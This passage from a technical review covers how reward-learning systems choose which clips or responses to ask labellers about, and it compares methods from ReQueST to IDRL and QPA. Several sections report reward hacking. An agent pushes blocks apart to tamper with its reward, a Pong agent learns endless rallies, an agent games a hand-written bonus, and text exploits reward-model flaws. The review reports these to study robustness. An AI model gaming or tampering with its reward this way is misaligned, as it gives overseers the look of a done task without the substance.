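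The measures of performance differed too. In navigation, the ablation scored the reward model's accuracy across the whole map. Uncertainty-seeking queries were well suited to raising this score because they gather at the edges of the goal and the trap, where an almost finished model still makes mistakes. But an agent that stays well away from the trap gains little from knowing its exact outline. Of the two sequential tasks, the ablation measured the agent's own performance only in *Car Racing*, where another query type mattered most. The results are consistent with the paper's explanation, but they could also mean that uncertainty-seeking queries improve the reward model more than they improve the agent.

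A query type may be useful even if removing it doesn't hurt performance. The comparison keeps the total number of labels fixed, so the other types get the removed type's share. Unchanged performance therefore means only that the removed type was no more useful than extra queries of the remaining types. Two types that provide similar information can each seem unnecessary when removed alone. In navigation, both the reward-minimising and the uncertainty-seeking queries ended up in or around the trap, so the system could learn about it without the reward-minimising ones. The ablation doesn't show whether uncertainty-seeking queries alone would have matched all four types. With only three seeds, it is also weak evidence about small differences.

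### How realistic the queries should be

Reddy and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on realism in the search for queries. They use "λ = ∞" for a search that chooses only the actions. The simulator computes the states that follow, so every step is possible under its dynamics.

The best value of λ was different in each task. An intermediate value worked best on MNIST. The navigation experiment compared only the two extremes, as a sanity check, and λ = 0 was essential because the agent can move at most 0.01 per step in a square with sides of length 1, so a realistic one-step query could never leave the starting corner. In *Car Racing*, λ = ∞ worked best.

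Reddy and colleagues give two reasons for the *Car Racing* result. The agent meets similar states in training and testing, so there is less to gain from asking about strange ones, and people would find unrealistic images hard to interpret and label. Raising λ alone did not make the clips comprehensible, so they also had to start each query from a real recorded state and limit what the search could change afterwards. Their simulator predicts each next state as a weighted mixture of five candidates, and the search could adjust only the actions and these weights.

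The right λ therefore depends on how much the agent's future environment will differ from the one the recordings came from, which a designer may not know. Experiments with a simulated labeller also can't show how much unrealistic clips would confuse a person.

### People label clips of a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated labeller with people. Collecting the simulator's data took 160 person-hours of exploration. The reward sketches then took only 10 person-hours, eight for the 500 random clips and two for the 200 optimised ones.

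In the arena with a cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent, which received the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of these were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

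A second arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. Two movable blocks stood in the way, and the distance between them determined the conventional agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST, which took its reward from the learned model instead, was the only method that could perform the task.

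Rahtz and colleagues kept only the reward-maximising and reward-minimising queries. They note that a reward model trained on random clips may not be robust, and that optimising for extreme predicted rewards exposes cases that an agent would otherwise exploit. They don't say why they dropped the other two types, but their reward model was a single network, so it had no ensemble disagreement to maximise.

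Their experiment does not measure how much the optimised clips helped. They varied the amount of feedback by taking fractions of the whole set, with random and optimised clips mixed together, and performance levelled off at about 250 sketches. They compared safety against an agent that learned by falling off the edge, so the result supports learning in a simulator rather than any particular way of choosing queries.

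Reward-maximising queries can expose reward hacking only if they maximise the same reward as the finished agent, as one failure shows. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed them perfectly would walk up to an apple and stand there. To make it eat, Rahtz and colleagues hand-wrote a bonus of 100 points for when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. They intended this to detect that the apple had disappeared. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, then looked back and did it again. The search for queries maximised only the learned reward, without the bonus, so it could not find this behaviour.

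### Training a language model to find disagreement

Query synthesis for text needs no learned simulator, because a language model can write the queries itself. Recent work trains language models to write responses on which reward models disagree. A person could then label these responses, but in the two main examples nobody does so for training.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. It attacks one reward model, the target, with the help of another. The simplest approach would be to reward the generator for any difference between their scores, but this could produce good responses that both models like to different degrees. The generator instead maximises

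R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the other model's score. T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to that prompt. The constant λ, unrelated to the one in ReQueST, is usually greater than 1, and the experiments tried values from 8 to 12. The generator therefore looks for text that the target rates above average and the other model rates very low. This combines the uncertainty-seeking and reward-maximising strategies, which ReQueST kept as separate queries.

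Bukharin and colleagues ran a test with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the response above average and the larger model scored it in roughly the bottom 5%. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate fell to 16% without the extra weight on the second model, and to zero without the requirement for a high target score. Undirected disagreement was therefore a poor way to find the errors that a language model would exploit.

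They also checked how disagreement relates to quality, again as judged by the larger model. The correlation was −0.70 among the generator's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Extreme disagreement was thus a useful warning of low quality, but disagreement was little help in judging which of two ordinary responses was better.

Adv-RM automatically turns each successful attack into a training comparison by marking the generator's response as rejected and an ordinary response that the target rates above average as preferred. Four people took part, but only in the evaluation, where they judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them. For three leading reward models, they confirmed that Adv-RM had found an error in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The errors were often crude. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to responses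 with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Judging by the 83% and 79%, the automatic labels would sometimes be wrong or would separate responses of similar quality. Replacing the people with another language model might not solve this. Where people confirmed 83% of the errors, the judge model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that such text may also fool judge models.

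About 1,000 automatically labelled comparisons made the reward model more robust. Training against it could continue for two to three times as many steps before quality began to fall, according to machine judges. The best quality reached during training improved only slightly in the simulated setting. A rival method, which added random responses from other prompts, was a strong baseline but less stable. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the result worse, perhaps because they were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It cannot find errors that both reward models share.

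In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two language models against each other in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. The Leader writes a response to a prompt. The Follower reads it and is trained to write an alternative that maximises the variance of an ensemble's predicted preferences between the two. The Leader is trained to minimise that variance, so it learns to write responses that make it hard for the Follower to find an alternative the ensemble disagrees about.

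Both players also pay a penalty for departing from their original behaviour, which serves much the same purpose as the realism term in ReQueST. With a penalty of weight τ, the Follower's ideal strategy is

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(variance / τ)

If two responses start out equally likely and one has a variance higher by τ, the higher-variance one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Formenti and colleagues prove that the game has a unique solution and that a simple update rule converges to it when there are finitely many prompts and responses and both penalties are positive. The proof does not cover the version for language models, which approximates this rule.

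The labeller was another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It supplied the comparisons that trained the five preference models in the ensemble, and later judged the generated pairs. On new comparisons of existing responses, the ensemble's predictions matched the labeller's choices 92% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance, and 59% in the tenth with the highest. Variance was a moderate guide to error. A randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

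A simpler score, the closeness of the average prediction to 0.5, did slightly better at 71%. This score works well for selecting from existing text but can be useless as a target for generating new text, because the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's response. Every preference model must give two identical responses a probability of 0.5. Variance avoids this problem because it is zero when all the models predict the same thing.

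Training produced more disagreement. On new prompts, 33.7% of the trained pair's comparisons exceeded a variance threshold, compared with 10% of the original models' comparisons. The trained pair's comparisons both exceeded the threshold and reversed the labeller's preference 9.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the original models. Training both models, rather than only the Follower, also seems to have kept the Follower's text more sensible. On an instruction-following test, the Follower satisfied every requirement in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed Leader.

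These yields are per comparison generated, but answers are usually scarcer than text. Among the trained pair's high-variance comparisons, 29.7% were errors. The rate among all the comparisons from the original models was 34.3%, so labelling those at random would have found more errors per answer. Labelling only their high-variance comparisons would have raised the rate to roughly 44%. Some of these errors are near-ties, which matter little. Counting only clear preferences, the rates among high-variance comparisons were about 26% for the original models and 22% for the trained pair. By this measure, generating plenty of ordinary text and asking about the high-variance comparisons would be at least as good a use of a labeller's time as training a generator, although a trained generator might find kinds of error that ordinary text does not contain.

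Some of the generated comparisons would also be hard for a person to judge. One prompt asks how many packs of 30 utensils, divided equally among knives, forks and spoons, are needed to get 50 spoons. The Leader reached the correct answer, 5, through incoherent reasoning, while the Follower gave a short, clear response with the wrong answer, 17. A labeller would have to decide whether the explanation or the result matters more. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on any of the errors they found, so it is unknown whether correcting them would make the ensemble more reliable.

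## Atari games and simulated robots: choosing among recorded clips

Most reward-learning systems use pool-based selection, which means they choose clips from recordings of the agent's training. This takes less work than synthesising clips, and every query shows something the agent can do. Experiments with games and simulated robots are the main test of ensemble disagreement in this setting. Simulated labellers answered the queries in almost all the comparisons, and six people answered them in one.

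### Asking about clips that divide the ensemble

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better clip or answered "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" answers were discarded. The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement.

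The system drew random pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, ten times as many as it would show the labeller. Each network predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and the system kept the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. For a robotics task with 700 answers, it therefore screened about 7,000 pairs. It asked for comparisons throughout training, and a quarter of those for robotics tasks used clips from an untrained agent at the start.

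The system as a whole worked well. With 700 answers, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so even the longest experiments needed only about five hours of their time.

### Mixed results against random queries

To test how much the choice of clips contributed, Christiano and colleagues replaced the screening with random selection and left the rest of the system unchanged. A simulated labeller gave all the answers, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Each robotics task had 700 answers and five runs, and each Atari game had 5,500 answers and three runs. They published the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, and commented only that choosing by variance impaired performance in some tasks. They called the method "a crude approximation" and said they would ideally have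 used the value of information.

Later summaries of these curves differ in emphasis. Gleave and Irving, whose own ensemble failed to beat random selection on text summaries, say the method improved sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, though results varied a lot between environments. Clarke's master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), describes improvement in some tasks, no significant difference in others and worse performance in the rest.

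The two summaries are compatible, but three quarters is less conclusive than it sounds. Three quarters of fifteen tasks is about eleven, and if the two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least eleven by chance about 6% of the time. With only three to five runs per curve, some of the individual wins and losses are probably noise. The ablation is therefore moderate evidence that choosing clips by disagreement helps on average, but poor evidence about any particular task.

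The result was clearer in a different ablation, where all the questions came from the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agents learned bizarre behaviour. In *Pong*, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had to be trained on answers about the agent's current behaviour, which random selection from fresh recordings already provides.

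Christiano and colleagues also doubted that asking for fewer answers would save much more money. They estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Clarke notes that a 2018 follow-up project left out active selection.

Clarke used a simple pole-balancing task and small grid worlds to look for the cause of the mixed results. Possible causes included asking too many questions at once, not retraining the reward model from scratch, and estimating uncertainty poorly. Clarke concluded that the benefit depends on how many answers the task requires for a good reward model and how often the agent produces informative behaviour. If a few answers about randomly chosen clips are enough, choosing clips more carefully can't save many questions. Selection also can't help much if all the clips are about equally informative.

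### Labellers with human-like faults

A labeller that always gives the right answer makes a test easy. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for reward learning with six simulated labellers. All six have access to the true reward, but five depart from perfect answers, each in one way.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher reward |
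| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip shows enough good behaviour |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip, with each step counting 10% less than the one after it |

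The Equal labeller's definition of "close" changes during training. Two clips tie if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over a clip of that length. For example, if an episode has 1,000 steps, a clip has 50 and the agent earns 400 per episode, then it earns 20 per clip on average, and two clips tie if their rewards differ by less than 2.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, none of these is a realistic person, since real people combine several faults. But an experimenter can add one fault at a time and see its effect.

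### Uncertainty against coverage

Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to compare six ways of selecting pairs of clips:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling picks the pairs with the highest variance in the preferences that three reward models predict.
- Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which one model's prediction is closest to 0.5. This is uncertainty sampling in the sense of Lewis and Gale.
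- Coverage sampling picks pairs that are spread out over the whole range of candidates.
- Two hybrids first shortlist uncertain pairs, by disagreement or by entropy, and then spread the questions over the shortlist.

Coverage sampling seeks novelty and ignores the reward model's predictions. It represents each pair of clips as a point by joining the states from both clips into one long list of numbers. It then tries to select pairs so that no candidate pair is far from the nearest selected one. The usual greedy procedure repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest selected pair. If the candidates were at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the procedure started from 0, it would add 10 and then 2.

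The test task was Quadruped, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The query budgets were 1,000 and 2,000. Over ten runs, disagreement and entropy sampling led to higher returns than the other methods. Coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling, and it took longer to compute.

One possible reason is that the recordings were already varied. The training method, PEBBLE, begins by having the agent explore without any reward from the labeller and try to reach as many different states as it can, so uniform sampling from the recordings already gives good coverage. Distance between states may also be a poor guide to which clips are worth comparing. Two clips of a robot lying on its back with its legs in different positions can be far apart as lists of numbers, but a labeller would learn nothing new from comparing them with other failures.

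This evidence is stronger than ReQueST's because it comes from ten runs rather than three, but it covers only one task. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary by task.

### Why near-ties can still be informative

With the Equal labeller and 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling received more ties than the other methods, but still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information even when the answer is a tie.

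The networks' predictions can differ widely for two clips that may be almost equally good, because the reward model adds up the predicted reward over every step of a clip, so small differences accumulate. Suppose that one network predicts 0.05 more reward per step for the first clip than for the second, and another predicts 0.05 less. Over 50 steps, the difference is 2.5 in each direction, so the first network gives a probability of 0.92 that the labeller will prefer the first clip, and the second gives 0.08.

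Training changes each network's predicted difference in proportion to the gap between the labeller's answer and the network's prediction. A tie counts as 0.5, so the gap is 0.42 for both networks, and each moves towards rating the clips equally. If the labeller had preferred the first clip, the gaps would have been 0.92 and 0.08. The tie therefore produces almost as much correction in total (0.84 compared with 1.00) and splits it equally between the networks.

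This explanation works less well for entropy sampling. If a model already predicts 0.5, a tie matches its prediction and doesn't change the model. Entropy sampling's advantage must have come from the pairs that did not tie, or from some other difference in the clips it selected.

Higher returns may also partly cause the ties. The threshold for a tie rises with the agent's average return, so the same difference in reward is more likely to count as a tie once the agent has improved. The result is good evidence that a set of queries with many ties isn't necessarily bad, but it doesn't show that the ties helped.

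### What near-ties ask of people

A simulated labeller can declare a tie effortlessly, but a person has to watch both clips, perhaps more than once, and look for a difference that may not exist. Queries chosen for their uncertainty can therefore take more effort per answer, and that extra effort is left out if methods are compared only by the number of answers they use.

Letting people say that two clips are equally good helps. On Quadruped, agents often learned more from the Equal and Skip labellers than from the Oracle, even though the Oracle always answered correctly. A likely reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal clips doesn't show how small the difference is, so training pushes their predicted rewards apart. These experiments selected queries by disagreement, so the results apply directly to a system that chooses its questions by uncertainty.

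Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to answer "can't tell", rather than "tie", when they did not understand a clip, but to keep such answers to a minimum. For a pole-balancing task, they warned contractors to expect many ties where the pole had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. The system discarded the "can't tell" answers, so they could not reduce the ensemble's disagreement. A system that selects clips by disagreement could therefore keep choosing similar ones that nobody can judge.

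In the Atari game *Qbert*, agents trained on real people's answers never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips were too short and confusing to judge. They compared high-variance clips with random ones using only a simulated labeller, so they did not test whether people found the high-variance clips harder to judge.

### How wrong answers hurt

Without a "tie" option, a person facing a near-tie has to guess. The Stochastic labeller also comes close to guessing on such pairs. If two clips differ in reward by 0.2, for example, it would choose the worse one 45% of the time. Uncertainty-seeking methods tend to select near-ties, so these errors should disadvantage them more than other methods. The Mistake labeller is just as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair, so its errors should not disadvantage any one selection method in particular.

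Lee and colleagues found that the two learning algorithms they tested were fairly efficient with correct answers but often performed poorly with the Stochastic or Mistake labeller. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model on slightly less confident answers (0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0). In five runs on a walking task with the Mistake labeller, it improved performance only marginally.

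All the agents in that comparison used disagreement sampling, so the comparison can't show whether errors would have harmed random queries less. This matters for applying the Quadruped result to people because human errors, if concentrated on close calls, would reduce the advantage of choosing queries by uncertainty more than a fixed error rate would.

Real answers were somewhat less useful than simulated ones in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues too. In the robotics tasks, a person's answer ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. In most Atari games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Possible causes include mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and their uneven pace of work, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.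 People's answers worked better than simulated ones in two tasks. One involved a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did better apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The other was the driving game *Enduro*, where an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, and people tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

### Recordings from other tasks

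In some applications, the agent cannot act while it is learning, so both the questions and the training have to rely on old recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* tests query selection in this setting. It first found that many standard data sets are useless for such tests. An agent trained on them with a reward of zero, or any other constant, often did about as well as one trained on the true reward. For instance, when the recordings show only expert behaviour, the training algorithm can simply imitate it. Such data can't be used to show that a method of choosing questions works, because the answers hardly affect the agent.

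The benchmark therefore concentrates on five data sets where the reward matters. A simulated labeller with access to the true reward answered the questions, and the benchmark measured uncertainty as the disagreement among an ensemble of seven networks. In the table, a score of 100 means the agent matches one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it matches one that acts at random. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly after ten rounds of questions.

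| Task | Agent's score, random queries | Agent's score, disagreement | Accuracy, random queries | Accuracy, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Choosing clips by disagreement gave a more accurate reward model in all five tasks and a better agent in four of them. In the traffic task, the agent was worse. This can happen because accuracy counts every comparison equally, including those that don't affect what the agent does.

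The gain in accuracy is more consistent than the gain in the agents' scores, which are averages over three runs. When the paper recalculates the scores with a mean that gives most weight to the middle run, the advantage of disagreement shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 for the running robot, but grows from 25.4 to 63.3 for the kitchen robot. When the agents were trained with a different algorithm, CQL, random queries did better than disagreement in both mazes (87.0 against 54.8 in the small one).

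The running-robot data also support Clarke's explanation. Disagreement had its largest advantage when the system began with 50 random questions. With 25, the initial ensemble was probably too poor to measure disagreement well, and with 100, the reward model was already good enough that further selection added little.

### Six people and a maze

The same project included a small test with six people, one of the few direct comparisons of disagreement-based and random selection that used human answers. The participants compared clips of an agent moving through the medium maze towards a goal. Retraining the ensemble after each answer would have taken too long, so each participant answered 100 queries in advance. The system then trained reward models on 15 of those answers, chosen either at random or by disagreement.

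With all six people's answers in a single pool of 600, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6. An agent with the true reward scored 134.6. With each person's answers kept separate, random selection did slightly better, averaging 119.75 against 117.25. Random selection did better for four of the six people, disagreement did better for one, and the two methods were practically tied for the sixth.

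The paper attributes this to the size of the pool, arguing that choosing 15 answers from 100 leaves little room for selection, whereas the full set of recordings offers far more pairs. This is plausible and fits the shift from slightly behind to level in the larger pool. But the test gives the explanation little support, since a pool six times as large still produced no meaningful advantage. A pool of 100 for 15 questions also provides about seven candidates per question, not much below the ten that Christiano and colleagues used.

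Noise in the answers could be another reason. The benchmark measures disagreement by counting how many networks favour each clip, so, like vote entropy, it ignores how confident the networks are. The method may have selected close comparisons, on which people's answers are least reliable. The test cannot separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about how tiring such questions are, because the participants answered all their queries before the system selected any.

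### How much behaviour to show

A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of clips may matter less than their length. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to balance the aims of several labellers, with a separate reward model for each. In its version of the running-robot task, one simulated labeller prefers speed and another prefers to save energy. The paper compares its default of selecting pairs uniformly with an entropy-based method that picks the most uncertain tenth of the candidates. Over five runs, the entropy-based method did consistently but only slightly better for both labellers.

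Adikari and colleagues also varied the length of the clips while keeping the number of queries at 300 per labeller. Agents trained on clips of 35 steps or a single step learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. Agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept getting better. The researchers conclude that how much behaviour each query covers matters significantly more than which clips the system selects.

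This conclusion depends on counting queries rather than the labeller's time. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Their contractors needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. They therefore used the shortest clips in that proportional range. A single step is clearly too short by this standard, since the labeller would spend most of the time working out what is happening. If the budget were in minutes, 50-step clips would lose some of their advantage over 35-step clips.

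Adikari and colleagues also ran a trial in which they labelled clips themselves. Each answered 200 queries with 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per answer. The trial did not compare ways of selecting the clips, so the evidence for the small gain from entropy-based selection still comes from simulated answers.

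## Uncertainty that does not affect the best policy

Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement helped in some simulated robot tasks and hurt in others. One explanation is that disagreement measures how much there is to learn about the reward, while the agent only needs to know which behaviour is best.

### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Given the answers so far, the reward lies between 8 and 10 for the highway, between 7 and 11 for the back road, and between −50 and 0 for the cliff road. Assume that every value in each range is equally likely and that the three rewards are independent.

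| Route | Average reward | Standard deviation | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 9 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Back road | 9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Cliff road | −25 | 14.4 | 0 |

An uncertainty-seeking system would ask about the cliff road, because the standard deviation of its reward is about twelve times the back road's. But the cliff road is worth at most 0 and the highway at least 8, so no answer would make the robot take the cliff road. If the system asks about the back road, there is a 50% chance that the road's reward is above 9. In those cases the reward averages 10, and the robot takes the back road. Otherwise it takes the highway, which is worth 9 on average. Asking about the back road raises the expected reward from 9 to 9.5.

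A system that asks for comparisons can also ask about uncertainty that doesn't affect the best policy. Every plausible reward model predicts that the labeller will prefer the highway to the cliff road, so a disagreement score would not select that pair. But the models might disagree about which of two accidents on the cliff road is worse, and the system would then ask about the accidents. The same objection applies to Infomax in text, where it may select two bad responses.

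The example depends on the rewards being independent. If the labeller's dislike of delay affected both the cliff road and the back road, an answer about the cliff road would also narrow the range for the back road, and might be worth having.

### Asking which of two good policies is better

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed around this objection. It gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot has only four moves, and only two policies (rules for choosing actions) could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs only two ratings, for the apple and the corn, instead of four.

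Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) works as follows:

1. The system draws several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and finds an approximately optimal policy for each. This is a use of Thompson sampling, and it produces a short list of candidate policies.
2. For every two candidates, the system calculates how uncertain it is about the difference between their returns (their total rewards). It picks the two with the most uncertain difference.
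3. It asks the query whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.
4. It updates the reward model and repeats the process. At the end, it trains an agent on the average of the plausible rewards.

If G(π) is the return that the system expects from policy π, given its current beliefs, steps 2 and 3 are

π₁, π₂ = the candidates that maximise H(G(π) − G(π′))

q = the query that maximises I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

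where H is entropy and I is mutual information. If the beliefs follow a normal distribution, step 2 picks the two policies whose difference has the highest variance, and step 3 picks the query that would leave the least variance.

A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards of all states, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their returns, which is why the cherry doesn't matter.

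In the delivery example, the cliff road isn't optimal under any plausible reward, so it isn't a candidate. The difference in reward between the highway and the back road has a variance of 1.67. Learning the back road's reward would reduce this to 0.33, learning the highway's would reduce it to 1.33, and learning the cliff road's would leave it at 1.67. The system therefore asks about the back road.

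Lindner and colleagues rejected the seemingly more direct approach of asking whatever reveals most about which policy is optimal. It would require a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable, and would waste queries on telling apart policies with nearly equal returns.

### Better agents without better reward models

The IDRL experiments used only simulated answers. In the clearest test, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of its movement. The table gives the regret after 20 queries. Regret is how much less return the agent got than one trained on the true reward.

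| How the system chose its queries | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain uncertainty reduction did slightly worse than random selection. IDRL did far better than either, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, which is strong evidence for the objection. IDRL's first queries were about clips near the robot's starting point, and its later queries moved further along the corridor as the robot learned to walk. The other methods spread their queries over the whole corridor.

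The corridor suited IDRL because the clips came from a fixed exploration policy that covered its full length, so many were irrelevant to a beginner. In a driving simulation, IDRL had only a small advantage over plain information gain. Every candidate clip there came from a policy that was optimal under some possible reward, so there may have been fewer useless questions to avoid.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural-network reward model and tested it on eight locomotion tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task. It learned faster than the alternatives on average, but did worse than random selection in a few tasks. The candidate policies also supplied extra clips to ask about, which accounted for part of the gain. Each run took about 80 hours on a GPU, compared with 20 for the simpler methods, so the extra computing makes sense only if answers are expensive.

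### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar kind of waste in PEBBLE and methods based on it. These methods keep old recordings for the agent to learn from again, and also select queries from them. Many of the selected clips show behaviour that the current policy would seldom produce. The answers may make the reward model more accurate for that behaviour, but they do little to help train the agent.

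Their motivating experiment used an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal in the far corner. A simulated labeller answered eight queries, one at a time, each comparing two five-step clips. Random selection and disagreement-based selection both tended to choose clips from outside the area the current agent visited. Selecting clips from the agent's latest behaviour led to much better performance.

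The remedy is to pick random pairs from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, which requires only one reward model. Hu and colleagues support this with an error bound. Let ε be the average error of the predicted reward over the states that the current policy visits, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces a reward's weight with each step into the future. The reward model adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the error in the estimated value of that policy, or 100ε when γ = 0.99. The bound does not depend on errors in states the policy never visits.

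They built the remedy into a system called QPA and compared it with PEBBLE, which selected clips by disagreement. A simulated labeller gave the answers, and each result is an average over five runs.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE with disagreement | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
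| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% success | 65% success | 92% success |

The choice of clips accounts for only part of QPA's advantage over PEBBLE in the table, because the two methods differed in two other ways. QPA took half of the agent's training data from recent trajectories, and it cut each labelled pair into many shorter pairs to get more training examples. In a test on three tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only the selection of queries, and performance still improved considerably. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the full set of recordings made QPA worse.

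They also ran a small test on the cheetah task with 100 answers from two people on their own team, who could skip pairs that were hard to judge. QPA again learned more from the answers than PEBBLE did.

Misalignment cannot explain every failure of disagreement sampling. Hu and colleagues note that misalignment does not arise in on-policy methods, which train only on the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used such methods and still got mixed results from disagreement sampling.

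Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combine recency and uncertainty in *DUO*, which selects clips that are close to the current policy and high in epistemic uncertainty, then uses clustering to filter out near-duplicates. They report better results than earlier methods with the same number of queries on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

### What the current policy does not reveal

The current policy may be far from the best one. A delivery robot that always took the highway would have only highway clips to ask about. It would learn the highway's reward precisely but never find out that the back road might be worth 11. IDRL avoids this because the back road is one of its candidates, whether or not the robot has ever taken it. QPA relies on the agent's training algorithm to add new behaviour to the recordings by rewarding varied actions. Hu and colleagues found that rewarding varied actions was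 important to QPA's performance.

Staying near the current policy is riskier when the agent will work in a different environment after training. In ReQueST's navigation task, agents whose labels covered only their own training behaviour never learned about a trap near the test starting point. Hu and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same tasks, so their experiments could not reveal this risk. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL, which aims for a good policy in one environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

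In the delivery example, suppose that after deployment a landslide closes both the highway and the back road, so the robot must either take the cliff road or cancel the delivery for a reward of −20. Without more information it should cancel, because the cliff road's average reward is −25. If it already knew the cliff road's reward, it would take that road whenever the reward was above −20, and its expected reward would rise from −20 to −16. Knowing the cliff road's reward is therefore worth 4 after a landslide and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a landslide is above one in nine, the cliff road is the best route to ask about.

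### Sending the agent to uncertain states

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach to QPA. Instead of restricting the questions to what the agent already does, their method, RUNE, pays the agent to visit states on which the reward models disagree. Uncertain behaviour then enters the pool of clips, and the system selects from that pool by disagreement as usual. The agent trains on

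total reward = mean of the predicted rewards + βₜ × standard deviation of the predicted rewards

βₜ = β₀ (1 − ρ)ᵗ

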